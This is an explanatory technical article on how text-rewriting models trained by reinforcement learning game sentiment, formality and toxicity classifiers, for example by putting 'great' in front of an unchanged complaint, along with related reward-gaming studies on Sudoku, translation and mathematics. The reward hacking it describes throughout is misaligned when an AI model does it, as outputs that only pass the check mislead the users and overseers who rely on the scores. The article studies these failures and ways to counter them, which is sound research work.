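# How text-rewriting models trained by reinforcement learning exploit sentiment, formality and toxicity classifiers

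## How a rewriting model is trained against an attribute classifier

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a sentence to change one attribute, such as sentiment, formality or toxicity, while keeping the rest of its meaning. The standard for judging the attribute is a competent human reader. Because human readers are slow and expensive, many systems learn instead from an attribute classifier, a separate model that estimates the probability that a text has the target attribute. Training adjusts the rewriting model to increase a reward, and the classifier's score is a large part of that reward. However, training can raise the score without changing the attribute, which results in a label flip (a change in the classifier's predicted label) on a text that a person would still call a complaint or an insult.

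*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of rewriting "The chicken was delicious" to have negative sentiment. "The chicken was bland" is a good output because it still describes how the chicken tasted. "The chicken was rude" is also negative, but it is useless because it no longer describes the taste. A formality rewrite must also keep the content, as in a pair from *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018), where "Gotta see both sides of the story" becomes "You have to consider both sides of the story."

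With enough such pairs, the model could be trained as in ordinary translation, to make the human rewrite probable whenever it gets the matching input. But pairs hardly ever occur naturally. People who post a bad review of a restaurant don't also post a good one that makes the same points in the same order, so somebody has to write the second one. Rao and Tetreault paid crowdworkers to rewrite about 106,000 informal sentences, had four experts review the work and reject what fell short, and recruited 85 of the more reliable workers to write four versions of every sentence in the tuning and test sets. Pairs are even harder to get for toxic text. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, call annotating it costly and ethically sensitive, and found that existing rewrites often stray from what the original sentence was arguing. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text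 Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, still name the shortage of pairs as one of their two main obstacles.

Single labeled sentences are much easier to get than sentences paired with human rewrites, since review sites hold millions of texts with star ratings. Labeled sentences don't include a correct rewrite for the model to learn from, but they are enough to train a classifier, which can score any output without a human rewrite to compare it with.

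### One training step

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, built a system called DIRR (for "direct reward"). Its policy, the rewriting model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input, is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Each training step begins with an input sentence followed by a special marker for the target style. The policy then generates the rewrite one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and three scorers score the result.

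The classifier comes first. In DIRR it is a small convolutional network, and the reward is the logarithm of its output:

style reward = log p(target attribute | output)

Because the reward is logarithmic, the model gains most by moving away from outputs that the classifier confidently puts in the wrong class. Raising the classifier's probability for the target class from 5% to 50% adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 95% adds only 0.64.

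Next comes a check on meaning. DIRR borrows it from machine translation, where Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, had developed a similarity score called SIM. It averages the vectors of the word pieces in each sentence and takes the cosine between the two averages, so word order plays no part. A length penalty, LP, multiplies it:

similarity reward = LP^0.25 × SIM(input, output), where LP = e^(1 − longer length / shorter length)

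(Liu and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would reward a mismatch in length; the form here is the original.) The penalty is mild, since a ten-token sentence that grows by one token loses about 2.5% of its similarity reward.

Wieting and colleagues added the length penalty after translation models trained on SIM alone drifted towards long outputs, often with repeated words, which SIM did not penalise. Penalising only long outputs then favoured short ones, so the final version penalises any difference in length. SIM had tracked human judgment fairly well on ordinary sentences, but it stopped doing so once a model was trained against it, even though the task was translation rather than rewriting and SIM measured meaning rather than an attribute.

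The last scorer measures fluency through perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. DIRR uses a second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the training sentences:

fluency reward = perplexity(input) − perplexity(output)

Under these terms, a policy that copies its input unchanged gets a perfect similarity score and a fluency reward of zero, which is no loss. It does poorly only on the classifier term, so nearly all the pressure to change the text comes from the classifier, while the similarity term rewards staying close to the input. Human rewrites of Yelp reviews stayed less close to their source sentences than DIRR's did, scoring 22.5 against them on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences, compared with 52.6 for DIRR.

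A weighted sum combines the separate scores into one number. For Yelp, Liu and colleagues set the weights at 2 for style, 20 for similarity and 2 for fluency. The terms are on different scales, so the weights alone don't show which one dominates. An edit that raises the classifier's probability for the target style from 5% to 95% gains 5.9 after weighting. It can lose 0.29 of its similarity reward, out of a maximum of 1, before its total falls below that of an unchanged copy with equal fluency. The sum also has smaller terms, one for reconstructing the input when no change of style is due and one from a discriminator that separates machine outputs from human sentences.

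Any weighted sum lets a good score on one term offset a bad score on another. *AMEND* (2026), a detoxification system that selects among candidate rewrites and uses no reinforcement learning, is designed around this problem. A rewrite that changes the topic entirely can get an acceptable total because it has almost no toxicity and reads well. *AMEND* ranks candidates with weights of 0.55 for low toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency. Under these weights, a fluent, harmless sentence about something else would score 0.70, and so would a fluent, faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.49. *AMEND* avoids the tie by discarding every candidate below fixed thresholds for meaning and fluency before it ranks the rest, but DIRR has no such filter.

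There is also no principled way to choose the weights. Liu and colleagues found settings that scored higher on the automatic measures than the ones they published, but higher automatic scores did not always go with better human ratings, so they read the outputs themselves before settling on values.

### How the reward changes the policy

The last part of the step is the update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, requires calculating how a tiny change in the parameters would change the reward. This is difficult because a rewrite consists of discrete words, and "delicious" can't change gradually into "bland". DIRR solves this problem in two ways, one for each kind of reward.

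REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does without a gradient through the words. The policy produces a sentence, the scorers return a number, and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of that sentence in proportion to the number:

gradient of expected reward = average of [reward(output) × gradient of log p(output)]

The scorer can be anything that returns a number, but that number applies to the whole sentence and doesn't show which words were responsible for it. Standard REINFORCE samples sentences from the policy, whereas DIRR takes the most probable token at each position and so produces only one candidate per input.

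Soft embeddings let the gradient pass through the classifier. A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector, called its embedding. Suppose the policy, at the last position of the chicken sentence, gives 70% to "bland", 20% to "cold" and 10% to "delicious". The system gives the classifier the average of the three vectors, weighted by these probabilities, instead of picking one word. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the training procedure can compute how the classifier's output would respond to a little more "bland" and a little less "delicious", and adjust the policy accordingly at each position.

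DIRR uses soft embeddings for its style reward and REINFORCE only for similarity and fluency, so its optimisation against the classifier is not strictly reinforcement learning. The policy gets a detailed signal about which words change the classifier's score, whether or not those words have anything to do with sentiment. During training, the classifier also receives blends of words that no human sentence contains. Exploits in DIRR are therefore good evidence of what happens when a policy optimises against a classifier, but weaker evidence that a method using only sampled sentences and their scores would find the same exploits, or find them as fast.

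*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) describes a system that uses REINFORCE for all three objectives, with weights of 1.0 for style and 0.5 each for meaning and fluency. A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words earned it, so the system stops after each word, completes the sentence several times at random, scores the completions, and credits the word with the change in the average score. *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a system closer to DIRR, which uses a policy gradient for content and a loss taken directly from the classifier for style. That system was also trained on sentence pairs, so it learned from human rewrites too.

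Much recent work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy samples a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's reward is compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The older method PPO, which Gu and colleagues still use, needs an extra model to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it reinforces the best candidate about as strongly when the candidates' scores differ by a hundredth of a point as when they differ by a whole point. GRPO also includes a KL penalty for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

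Yu and colleagues brought GRPO to detoxification, starting from language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that they had first trained on a small set of human rewrites. Their reward is shorter than DIRR's:

reward = λ × p(non-toxic | output) + similarity(input, output)

The reward has no fluency term, but the outputs stayed fluent, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty and a limit on the size of each update. They sample four candidates per input, a small group compared with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to run with many samples because an output's advantage is measured only against the other outputs in its group.

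### The data, and what a classifier learns from it

Four data sets recur in this work.

- Yelp: single sentences from business reviews with a positive or negative label, about 450,000 for training, plus 1,000 test sentences for which Li and colleagues commissioned human rewrites.
- Amazon: the same arrangement for product reviews, with about 555,000 training sentences.
- GYAFC: the 110,000 informal and formal pairs that Rao and Tetreault built from the forum Yahoo Answers. DIRR ignores the pairing and uses only the labels.
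- ParaDetox: about 11,000 toxic sentences with human non-toxic rewrites, 671 of them for testing.

A reward classifier is the attribute classifier whose score is used to train the rewriting model. It learns to predict the labels of sentences written by people, such as restaurant reviews and answers to strangers' questions, and it can use any feature that correlates with the label, relevant or not. None of those people was trying to raise a classifier's score. During the rewriting model's training, the classifier scores edits by a model trained only to raise that score, so high accuracy on human sentences is weak evidence of how well it will score those edits.

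Even a modest change in the type of text can make a classifier less accurate. Working only with human-written text, Rao and Tetreault took a formality classifier trained on randomly chosen Yahoo Answers sentences and applied it to two topic areas of the same site. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with human judgments. Retraining on 5,000 newly rated sentences from each area raised the correlation to 0.56, which is still not good.

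A sentiment classifier can rank rewrites in the opposite order from human raters. Li and colleagues trained their best system without any classifier reward; it deletes phrases typical of one sentiment and inserts phrases typical of the other. Human raters gave its Yelp outputs 4.0 out of 5 for matching the target sentiment, and gave human-written rewrites 4.5. Liu and colleagues later tested both sets with a classifier they used only for evaluation. It assigned the target label to 89.0% of the system's outputs and 70.7% of the human rewrites. DIRR, which was trained against a classifier, reached 94.2%.

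## How training turns a classifier's mistake into a habit

A classifier that misjudges one text in a thousand looks excellent on a test set, where each kind of mistake is only as common as in ordinary writing. Training against the classifier changes those frequencies, because each update makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scored well.

### How a rare trick spreads

In an invented example, the starting policy responds to a typical complaint by putting a stray "great" in front of the unchanged sentence one time in a thousand, and the classifier scores the result 0.98 for positive sentiment. With four candidates per input, as in the detoxification system of Yu and colleagues, this trick turns up in about one group in 250. If the other three candidates actually change the sentiment and score 0.70 each, GRPO gives the trick an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update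 raises the probability of the trick and lowers that of the real rewrites. The policy then samples the trick slightly more often, and each new sample leads to another update that makes it more likely.

The trick also spreads across inputs because a single network produces every rewrite. "Great" raises the score of almost any complaint, so groups of samples from unrelated inputs all increase its probability. "Bland" gets less of this reinforcement because it suits only source sentences that praise food.

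Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this loop into an equation. They study language models that learn from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, and assume that the check accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the check accepts an output, and q the share of errors among the accepted outputs. Under idealised gradient ascent:

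growth rate of log(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × D²)

D is the distance between the gradient that makes accepted errors more probable and the gradient that makes correct outputs more probable. The term q × D² is never negative, and for a given D it grows with q, so it favours errors more strongly when they are already common. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour errors over correct outputs. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs q × D², the share of errors falls.

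The effect of training on correctness therefore depends on the share of accepted outputs that are errors at the start. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell from the outset when that share was 50%. At 30% it rose before it fell, and at 10% it rose along with the reward until the simulation ended.

Training on a model's own samples can't reinforce a trick the model never produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a specific film quotation, with no reward for near misses. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned to do so after some 40 steps without progress, but one that began at about 0.5% never learned. When the reward gave partial credit for similar strings, models could learn behaviour they had almost no chance of producing at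 first.

An attribute classifier also gives partial credit. A word that moves the score from 0.30 to 0.45 puts its sentence ahead of the others in the group, so training can reinforce that word. With DIRR's soft embeddings, the policy doesn't need to sample the word, because "great" yields a small gradient on every input even when its probability is 0.001.

### Three reasons why classifiers reward bad text

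*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) names three causes of the mistakes that training amplifies: wrong labels that follow a pattern, correlations that occur naturally in the classifier's training data, and covariate shift, where the kind of text the classifier judges changes but the correct labelling rule does not. None of the paper's experiments changes an attribute such as sentiment. Its controlled tests use Sudoku, because the researchers could plant a flaw in the classifier's data and still check every output. The policy gets the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and fills in the rest. Its reward is the classifier's probability that the finished grid is valid.

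To test the effect of label noise, the researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The valid half included 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the data, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier labelled 99.3% of the test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried on it. During the policy's training, the share of its grids that ended in 7 rose to around 85%. Its average reward went above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

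The 500 errors did so much damage because they shared a feature. If they had been scattered at random, the classifier would probably have had no pattern to learn from them. Sentiment labels taken from star ratings are wrong whenever a happy customer's review contains a complaint, and those errors are most dangerous if the complaints resemble one another. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found worse exploitation when the reward model had learned from noisy labels or less data, although the experiment picked the best of many samples instead of training a policy.

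Correct labels don't prevent the problem. In another Sudoku test, every label was right, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit among the last nine, which no valid grid does. A classifier could do very well by checking for little besides that repeat, and this one scored 99.9% on its test set. In the first 1,500 training steps, the policy produced about 133,000 grids without such a repeat, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The classifier gave those invalid grids an average score of 0.983, only slightly below the 0.999 it gave the valid ones.

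Pang and colleagues found the same kind of correlation in translation. They used a model trained on experts' error annotations of Chinese-to-English translations to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and a policy trained against this model came to put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy favoured "conduct", a token that made up 0.01% of the data and was error-free about 95% of the time, and produced phrases like "has been able to conduct the military information". In a further run, it favoured "in accordance with". BLEU, measured against human translations, was 23.1 before this training and did not exceed 21.0 in any run. In rewriting, the equivalent tokens are product nouns that happen to occur in good reviews.

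To test covariate shift, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 0.1% of invalid grids ending in 1 and 65.9% of those ending in another digit. The reward again passed 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid. A summarising model showed the same effect with real text. Its reward came from a faithfulness classifier trained on no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and over 90% of the summaries the model learned to write were one or two tokens long.

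BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, was trained on almost no repetitive translations. It scored translations of long passages about the same whether more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats (42.7) or less than 20% were (42.3). Training a translation model against BLEURT raised the test score from 63.9 to 65.5 and made the long translations steadily more repetitive. Malformed rewrites of reviews and forum posts score well because of the same kind of gap in an attribute classifier's training data.

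These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't estimate how often it does. The planted flaws were extreme, and Pang and colleagues set the KL penalty in the Sudoku tests to whatever strength gave the highest reward, which favours the policy that exploits the classifier best. But test accuracy did not reveal the flaws in any of the three cases. The classifiers were right on 99.3%, 99.9% and 96.5% of test grids, yet the policies trained against them produced mostly invalid grids.

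### What the KL penalty can hold back

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact form. For a fixed input, write π(y) for the policy's probability of output y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine:

J = β Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

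The numerator inside the logarithm doesn't add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a divergence between the policy and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

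For a trick and an honest rewrite of the same sentence, Z cancels and leaves a simple ratio. Suppose the honest rewrite has a reference probability of 0.2 and a total reward of 0.70, and the trick has 0.001 and 0.98:

π*(trick) / π*(honest) = (0.001 / 0.2) × exp((0.98 − 0.70) / β) = 0.005 × exp(0.28 / β)

At β = 0.1, the exponential is about 16, which makes the trick 0.08 times as likely as the honest rewrite. Halving β to 0.05 squares the exponential to about 270, and the trick becomes 1.35 times as likely. The two are equally likely at β of about 0.053. At β = 0.02, the trick is about 6,000 times as likely, so the model almost never produces the honest rewrite.

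If the reference model can produce 50 such insertions, each with the same probability and reward, then at β = 0.1 each one is rare, but together they are about four times as likely as the one honest rewrite. Honest rewrites also come in variants, so the outcome depends on which group is larger.

Without any penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however improbable that output was at the start. Korbak and colleagues object mainly to the loss of variety. Rewriting needs only one good output per input, so the greater harm there is that the remaining output may be one that exploits a classifier's mistake. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so such outputs may be rarer in practice than the formula implies.

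No single value of β is safe for every system, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A strong penalty also holds back real improvements that the reference model is unlikely to produce, and it does little against bad text that the reference model already produces fairly often. In the BLEURT experiment, repetition remained a problem even at the larger values of β that Pang and colleagues tried.

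### Why a similarity reward favours small edits

The similarity reward protects the content, but it also favors edits that change almost nothing. A genuine positive rewrite of the complaint "The service was slow and the soup arrived cold" is "The service was quick and the soup arrived hot." Any reasonable measure of similarity will lower the reward for this rewrite, because replacing two words with their opposites changes the meaning. Adding "great" to the front of the complaint replaces no words, so it should lose less of the reward.

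Suppose the classifier gives both versions 0.95, and the similarity scores are 0.85 for the honest rewrite and 0.95 for the trick. With equal weights, the totals are 1.80 and 1.90. At β = 0.05, that gap alone multiplies the odds in favour of the trick by exp(2), or about 7. For the trick to gain this advantage, the classifier only has to score it about as high as the honest rewrite.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) had crowdworkers measure how much of a sentence has to change to transfer its style. The average was 23% of the words for sentiment (Yelp) and 39% for formality (GYAFC), or about two words in an average 8-word sentence and five in an average 13-word one. A similarity reward that counts shared words should therefore favour small edits more strongly in formality transfer than in sentiment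 transfer. One that compares meanings may not, since a formal sentence can mean the same as an informal one.

DIRR's outputs fit this account, as they stayed much closer to their sources than human rewrites did. They don't prove it, because a policy that made small edits without exploiting the classifier would also stay close to its sources.

Combining the rewards with a harmonic mean doesn't remove the trick's advantage. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) uses the harmonic mean of the classifier's probability and a content score, which is low whenever either part is low. Plain copies and fluent sentences about something else therefore get a low reward, but the trick scores well on both parts. With the invented scores above and equal weights, its harmonic mean is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the honest rewrite.

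Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a related result for GRPO in a simplified model. If the total treats two rewards alike and one is easier to earn, training ends up with the behaviour that earns the easier one, even if the policy first favoured the other. They also trained language models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones, and some learned to give a bare, wrong answer. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts when the two rewards were simply added, and 58.1% when a short answer earned credit only if it was also correct.

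The similarity reward is easier to earn than the classifier reward, because a model can get all of it by copying the input. One remedy would be to credit similarity only when the classifier accepts the output. Copying would then earn nothing, but the model could still earn both rewards with an edit that fools the classifier and keeps the text similar.

### Rewarding whole sentences or single words

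GRPO gives every token in a sentence the same credit. To get a more precise signal, Upadhyay and colleagues trained a classifier based on the language model BERT and searched it for the attention head (a component that weighs the words of a sentence against one another) that best picks out the words carrying the style. They deleted the words each head weighted most heavily and chose the head for which this changed the classifier's score most.

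During training, the words that this head ranks highest in an output count as style words, and each of them receives

style reward = p(target attribute | output) − 0.5

The remaining words get a content reward instead of a style reward. It ranges from −1 to +1 and is higher when a word appears in the source near the same position and next to the same neighbours. All words also get a fluency reward. The weights are 2 for style, 1 for content and 0.5 for fluency.

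This arrangement no longer penalises a legitimate word such as "bland" for being absent from the source, which removes much of the bias towards small edits. But it also exempts any other word that the head ranks highly. If the output scores 0.98, an added "great" receives 0.96 after weighting if it counts as a style word, compared with −1 if it counts as a content word. Upadhyay and colleagues also reward each word only for itself, ignoring its effect on later words. If a misplaced word makes the next one improbable, the fluency penalty falls on the next word, so training does not discourage the misplaced one.

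Word-level rewards also speed up the search. Upadhyay and colleagues compared theirs with the older method of scoring random completions, using the same model and starting point. Their system reached its highest reward after 25,000 training episodes on Yelp and 40,000 on GYAFC, compared with 74,000 and 83,000 for the older method. Word-level rewards presumably also credit the wrong words faster. The ellipsis and "conduct" in Pang and colleagues' translations both came from a word-level reward, whereas their sentence-level rewards led to very short or repetitive texts. The tasks and reward models differed, so that comparison is only suggestive. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), which concerns open-ended generation, a token-level reward model still gave high rewards to tokens inside a sentence that the text had already repeated.

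Human ratings suggest that Upadhyay and colleagues' policy doesn't rely mainly on tricking classifiers. Raters gave 48% of its Yelp outputs a 4 or 5 out of 5 on all three of style, content and fluency, compared with 29% for the older method. But a classifier and human raters still disagreed about its best version on GYAFC. A classifier not used in training assigned the target label to 98.9% of that version's outputs and 86.4% of the human rewrites, while human raters scored the human rewrites higher on style, by 4.65 to 4.32. In one published example, "well that is just the way it is I guess" becomes "that is just the way it is, i would advise." The new ending sounds more formal, but it replaces the speaker's resignation with advice.

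Word-level rewards probably help a policy find single-word tricks faster, though none of these experiments counted such tricks under both kinds of reward. Sentence-level rewards offer little protection, because when a policy's candidates are near-copies of the input that differ in a word or two, comparing their scores identifies the word responsible almost as well as an attention head would.

### When the score and the quality part

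*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pattern with learned reward models, in which true quality rises as the policy moves away from its starting point and then falls while the reward keeps rising. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a clear case, in which a model was trained against a weak evaluator and its solutions were also checked with a stricter one. The share of solutions that passed the weak evaluator climbed to 0.86, while the share that passed the stricter one peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then dropped to 0.12. Sustained exploitation began only around step 164, after a phase in which solutions did not overtly use a loophole but only partly met the stricter standard.

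The decline can come much sooner. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train language models on mathematics, with rewards from models that score each step of a solution. With one of these reward models, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps as accuracy fell to zero. In another test, GRPO raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from wording.

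GRPO may help cause the decline, because dividing by the spread of the scores amplifies small differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes a collapse in image generation to this amplification, with picture quality breaking down around step 160 while the score kept rising. A rewriting policy already trained on human examples is exposed to the same effect. Its candidates that don't exploit the classifier will often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny lead from a stray word produces a full-sized update.

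None of these three studies involves rewriting, and their step counts depend on settings such as the learning rate. Quality also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the reward without changing quality. Putting "great" in front of an intact complaint is an example of the latter. A person would judge the sentiment exactly as before, so there is no drop in quality to notice.

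The GRPO experiment closest to rewriting is by Moya and colleagues, who had a small language model replace a string of digits according to fixed rules. The automatic check tested only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two. Before GRPO, the model had been trained on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were errors that would pass this check, so it had already been taught the trick. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

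Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect such a failure from the training record, even if it includes every output, score and gradient, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers had been right. When they supplied the true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the updates, correctness reached 95.2%.

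## Sentiment words added to an unchanged sentence

The "great" in the earlier examples comes from a real training run. Liu and colleagues trained DIRR on Yelp reviews after removing its fluency reward and its naturalness discriminator, which distinguishes machine outputs from human sentences. The policy learned to start its outputs with a strong sentiment word and then copy the input with few or no changes. A classifier assigned the target sentiment to 95.2% of these outputs. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every output, the figure fell to 58.4%.

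Before the deletion, this policy looked successful by the usual measurements. Its accuracy was a point higher than the complete system's, and both scored 20.7 on BLEU against human rewrites. The 95.2% came from a fastText classifier used only for evaluation, which is a simpler model than the convolutional network that supplied the reward. Adding sentiment words worked on both kinds of classifier because both respond strongly to the same words.

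The drop of 36.8 points means that at least 368 of the 1,000 outputs got the target label only because of their first word. Exact copies of the test sentences get the target label 4.1% of the time, far below 58.4%, so many outputs must also have changed after the first word. Some of those changes may have been real rewriting, and others may have been more trigger words, which strongly shift the classifier's score wherever they appear.

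### Why BLEU favours the edge of the sentence

Liu and colleagues published example outputs from another variant, DIRR-BLEU, which used BLEU instead of SIM as its content reward. The table compares these with the complete DIRR's outputs for the same inputs. Self-BLEU and self-SIM measure how close each output is to its source, and an exact copy scores 100.

| Model | Output | Self-BLEU | Self-SIM |
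|---|---|---|---|
| DIRR-BLEU | "great this was my first stop …" | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| DIRR | "this was my best stop …" | 64.8 | 81.9 |
| DIRR-BLEU | "great a frozen patty …" | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| DIRR | "just a great patty …" | 70.7 | 88.5 |
| DIRR-BLEU | "great wendy 's has been know to be cheap …" | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| DIRR | "wendy 's has been great …" | 57.2 | 84.9 |

In the last pair, the rewrite adds "great" but leaves the complaint about stingy drink refills unchanged. The first pair is less clear-cut because its source describes a first stop in looking for a wedding dress and expresses no opinion, so even an honest writer would have to add one.

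The frozen patty shows the effect of position by itself. The source has ten tokens, counting the full stop, and each model replaced exactly one. DIRR-BLEU replaced "just", the first token, and DIRR replaced "frozen", the third. BLEU takes the output's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four, finds the fraction of each that also occur in the source, and combines the four fractions in a geometric mean. The first token belongs to only one run of each length, so replacing it costs one match each time:

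(9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7)^(1/4) = 0.880

The third token belongs to two pairs, three triples and three runs of four:

(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) = 0.707

In the published scores, the whole 17.3-point gap comes from the new word's position. SIM ignores word order, so its 6.1-point gap arises only because "frozen" contributes more to the sentence's average vector than "just" does. Changing the last token lowers BLEU no more than changing the first, so BLEU explains why the word goes at an edge of the sentence, but not why it goes at the front.

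SIM weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With DIRR's published weight of 20 and its length penalty, the similarity reward still favors the trick by about 1.2 points in the patty example, 2.3 in the wedding dress example and 3.2 in the drink refills example. The policy that scored 95.2% was trained with SIM. Liu and colleagues saw more of these outputs with BLEU, though they give no count. The BLEU variant also stayed closer to the wording of its sources than DIRR (self-BLEU of 59.4 against 52.6), with almost the same self-SIM and a lower accuracy of 91.3%.

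*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that a content measure should allow for the intended change of style, which neither BLEU nor SIM does. Its content measure accepts words that a style rewrite would plausibly contain, so replacing "cheap" with "great" need not count as lost content. An output that repeats the source still gets the highest content score, but a second measure compares how likely the output is as a style rewrite with how likely it is as a paraphrase or repetition. A copied complaint with "great" added in front should score poorly on the second measure.

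### Why perplexity hardly notices

Perplexity averages over the whole sentence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity can't distinguish one glaring fault in a human-written sentence from slight awkwardness throughout a machine-written one. Suppose a rewriting model adds "great" to the start of a 12-token complaint with a perplexity of 200, about the average for unchanged Yelp test sentences. Suppose also that the language model used for scoring gives "great" a probability of 1 in 50, because it is a common way to open a review, and that the next word becomes a hundred times less probable than before, because it follows "great" unnaturally. The perplexity of the new sentence is 256, the same as for a rewrite in which every word is about 22% less probable than in the original.

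Average perplexity was just as uninformative. The first-word policy's outputs scored 353, which is worse than the full DIRR (292) and human rewrites (236), but better than the model the policy was trained from (392) and similar to three older systems (346 to 362).

An added phrase can also be fluent on its own. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for three-word phrases that flip a sentiment classifier's label when placed before any movie-review sentence. The most effective phrase from an unrestricted search, "vividly thought-provoking captivating", cut accuracy on negative sentences from 89% to 9%. They then restricted the search to common grammatical patterns and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. The restricted search still found phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality", with accuracy falling to 12%. The penalty covered only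 the phrase, not the point where it joins the sentence, which is where a stray word is easiest to spot.

### Training a discriminator against the trick

The naturalness discriminator in DIRR is an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. It estimates f, the probability that a sentence is human-written, and it trains alongside the policy to maximise

average of log f(human sentence) + average of log(1 − f(output))

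The policy receives

naturalness reward = log f(output)

with a weight of 0.5. This reward reaches the policy through soft embeddings, as the classifier's does, so the policy also learns which words give it away.

The discriminator needs no rule about first words, because any pattern that is commoner in outputs than in human writing helps it. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share h of human sentences and a share o of outputs, and the discriminator looks at nothing else. It then does best by maximising h log f + o log(1 − f), which gives

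f = h / (h + o)

If "great" before an intact complaint makes up 0.1% of human sentences and 30% of outputs, f is about 0.003. After weighting, such an output scores 2.5 points lower than one whose pattern is equally common in both, which roughly cancels the advantage SIM gives the trick. The penalty shrinks to 0.85 points when the trick makes up 1% of outputs, and disappears at 0.1%. Even an ideal discriminator therefore makes the trick rare without eliminating it. Because it does not measure sentiment, it also passes natural-sounding sentences that keep the complaint.

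With both the fluency reward and the discriminator restored, accuracy was 94.2%, and it fell only to 88.2% when Liu and colleagues deleted the first words. They credit mainly the discriminator, because they consider perplexity too insensitive to this fault. That is plausible, but they report no deletion result for a system with only one of the two terms, so the fluency reward may also have helped.

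The remaining drop of six points is hard to interpret, because deleting the first word of an honest positive sentence like "Great food and friendly staff" could well change its label. The test also misses trigger words later in the sentence. "This was my best stop" keeps its "best", and a reader would have to judge whether it is a fair rewrite of "my first stop". Liu and colleagues don't report a baseline from applying the same deletion to human rewrites. If human rewrites also lost six points, the drop would be no evidence of cheating, but a loss of only one or two would suggest that some of the trick remained.

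Human ratings give some reason to doubt the classifier's score even for the complete system. Three raters each scored 100 Yelp outputs from DIRR and from B-GST, an older system that deletes sentiment phrases and has a language model fill in new ones. Both systems averaged 2.42 out of 3 for style, although the classifier had scored DIRR at 94.2% and B-GST at 86.0%.

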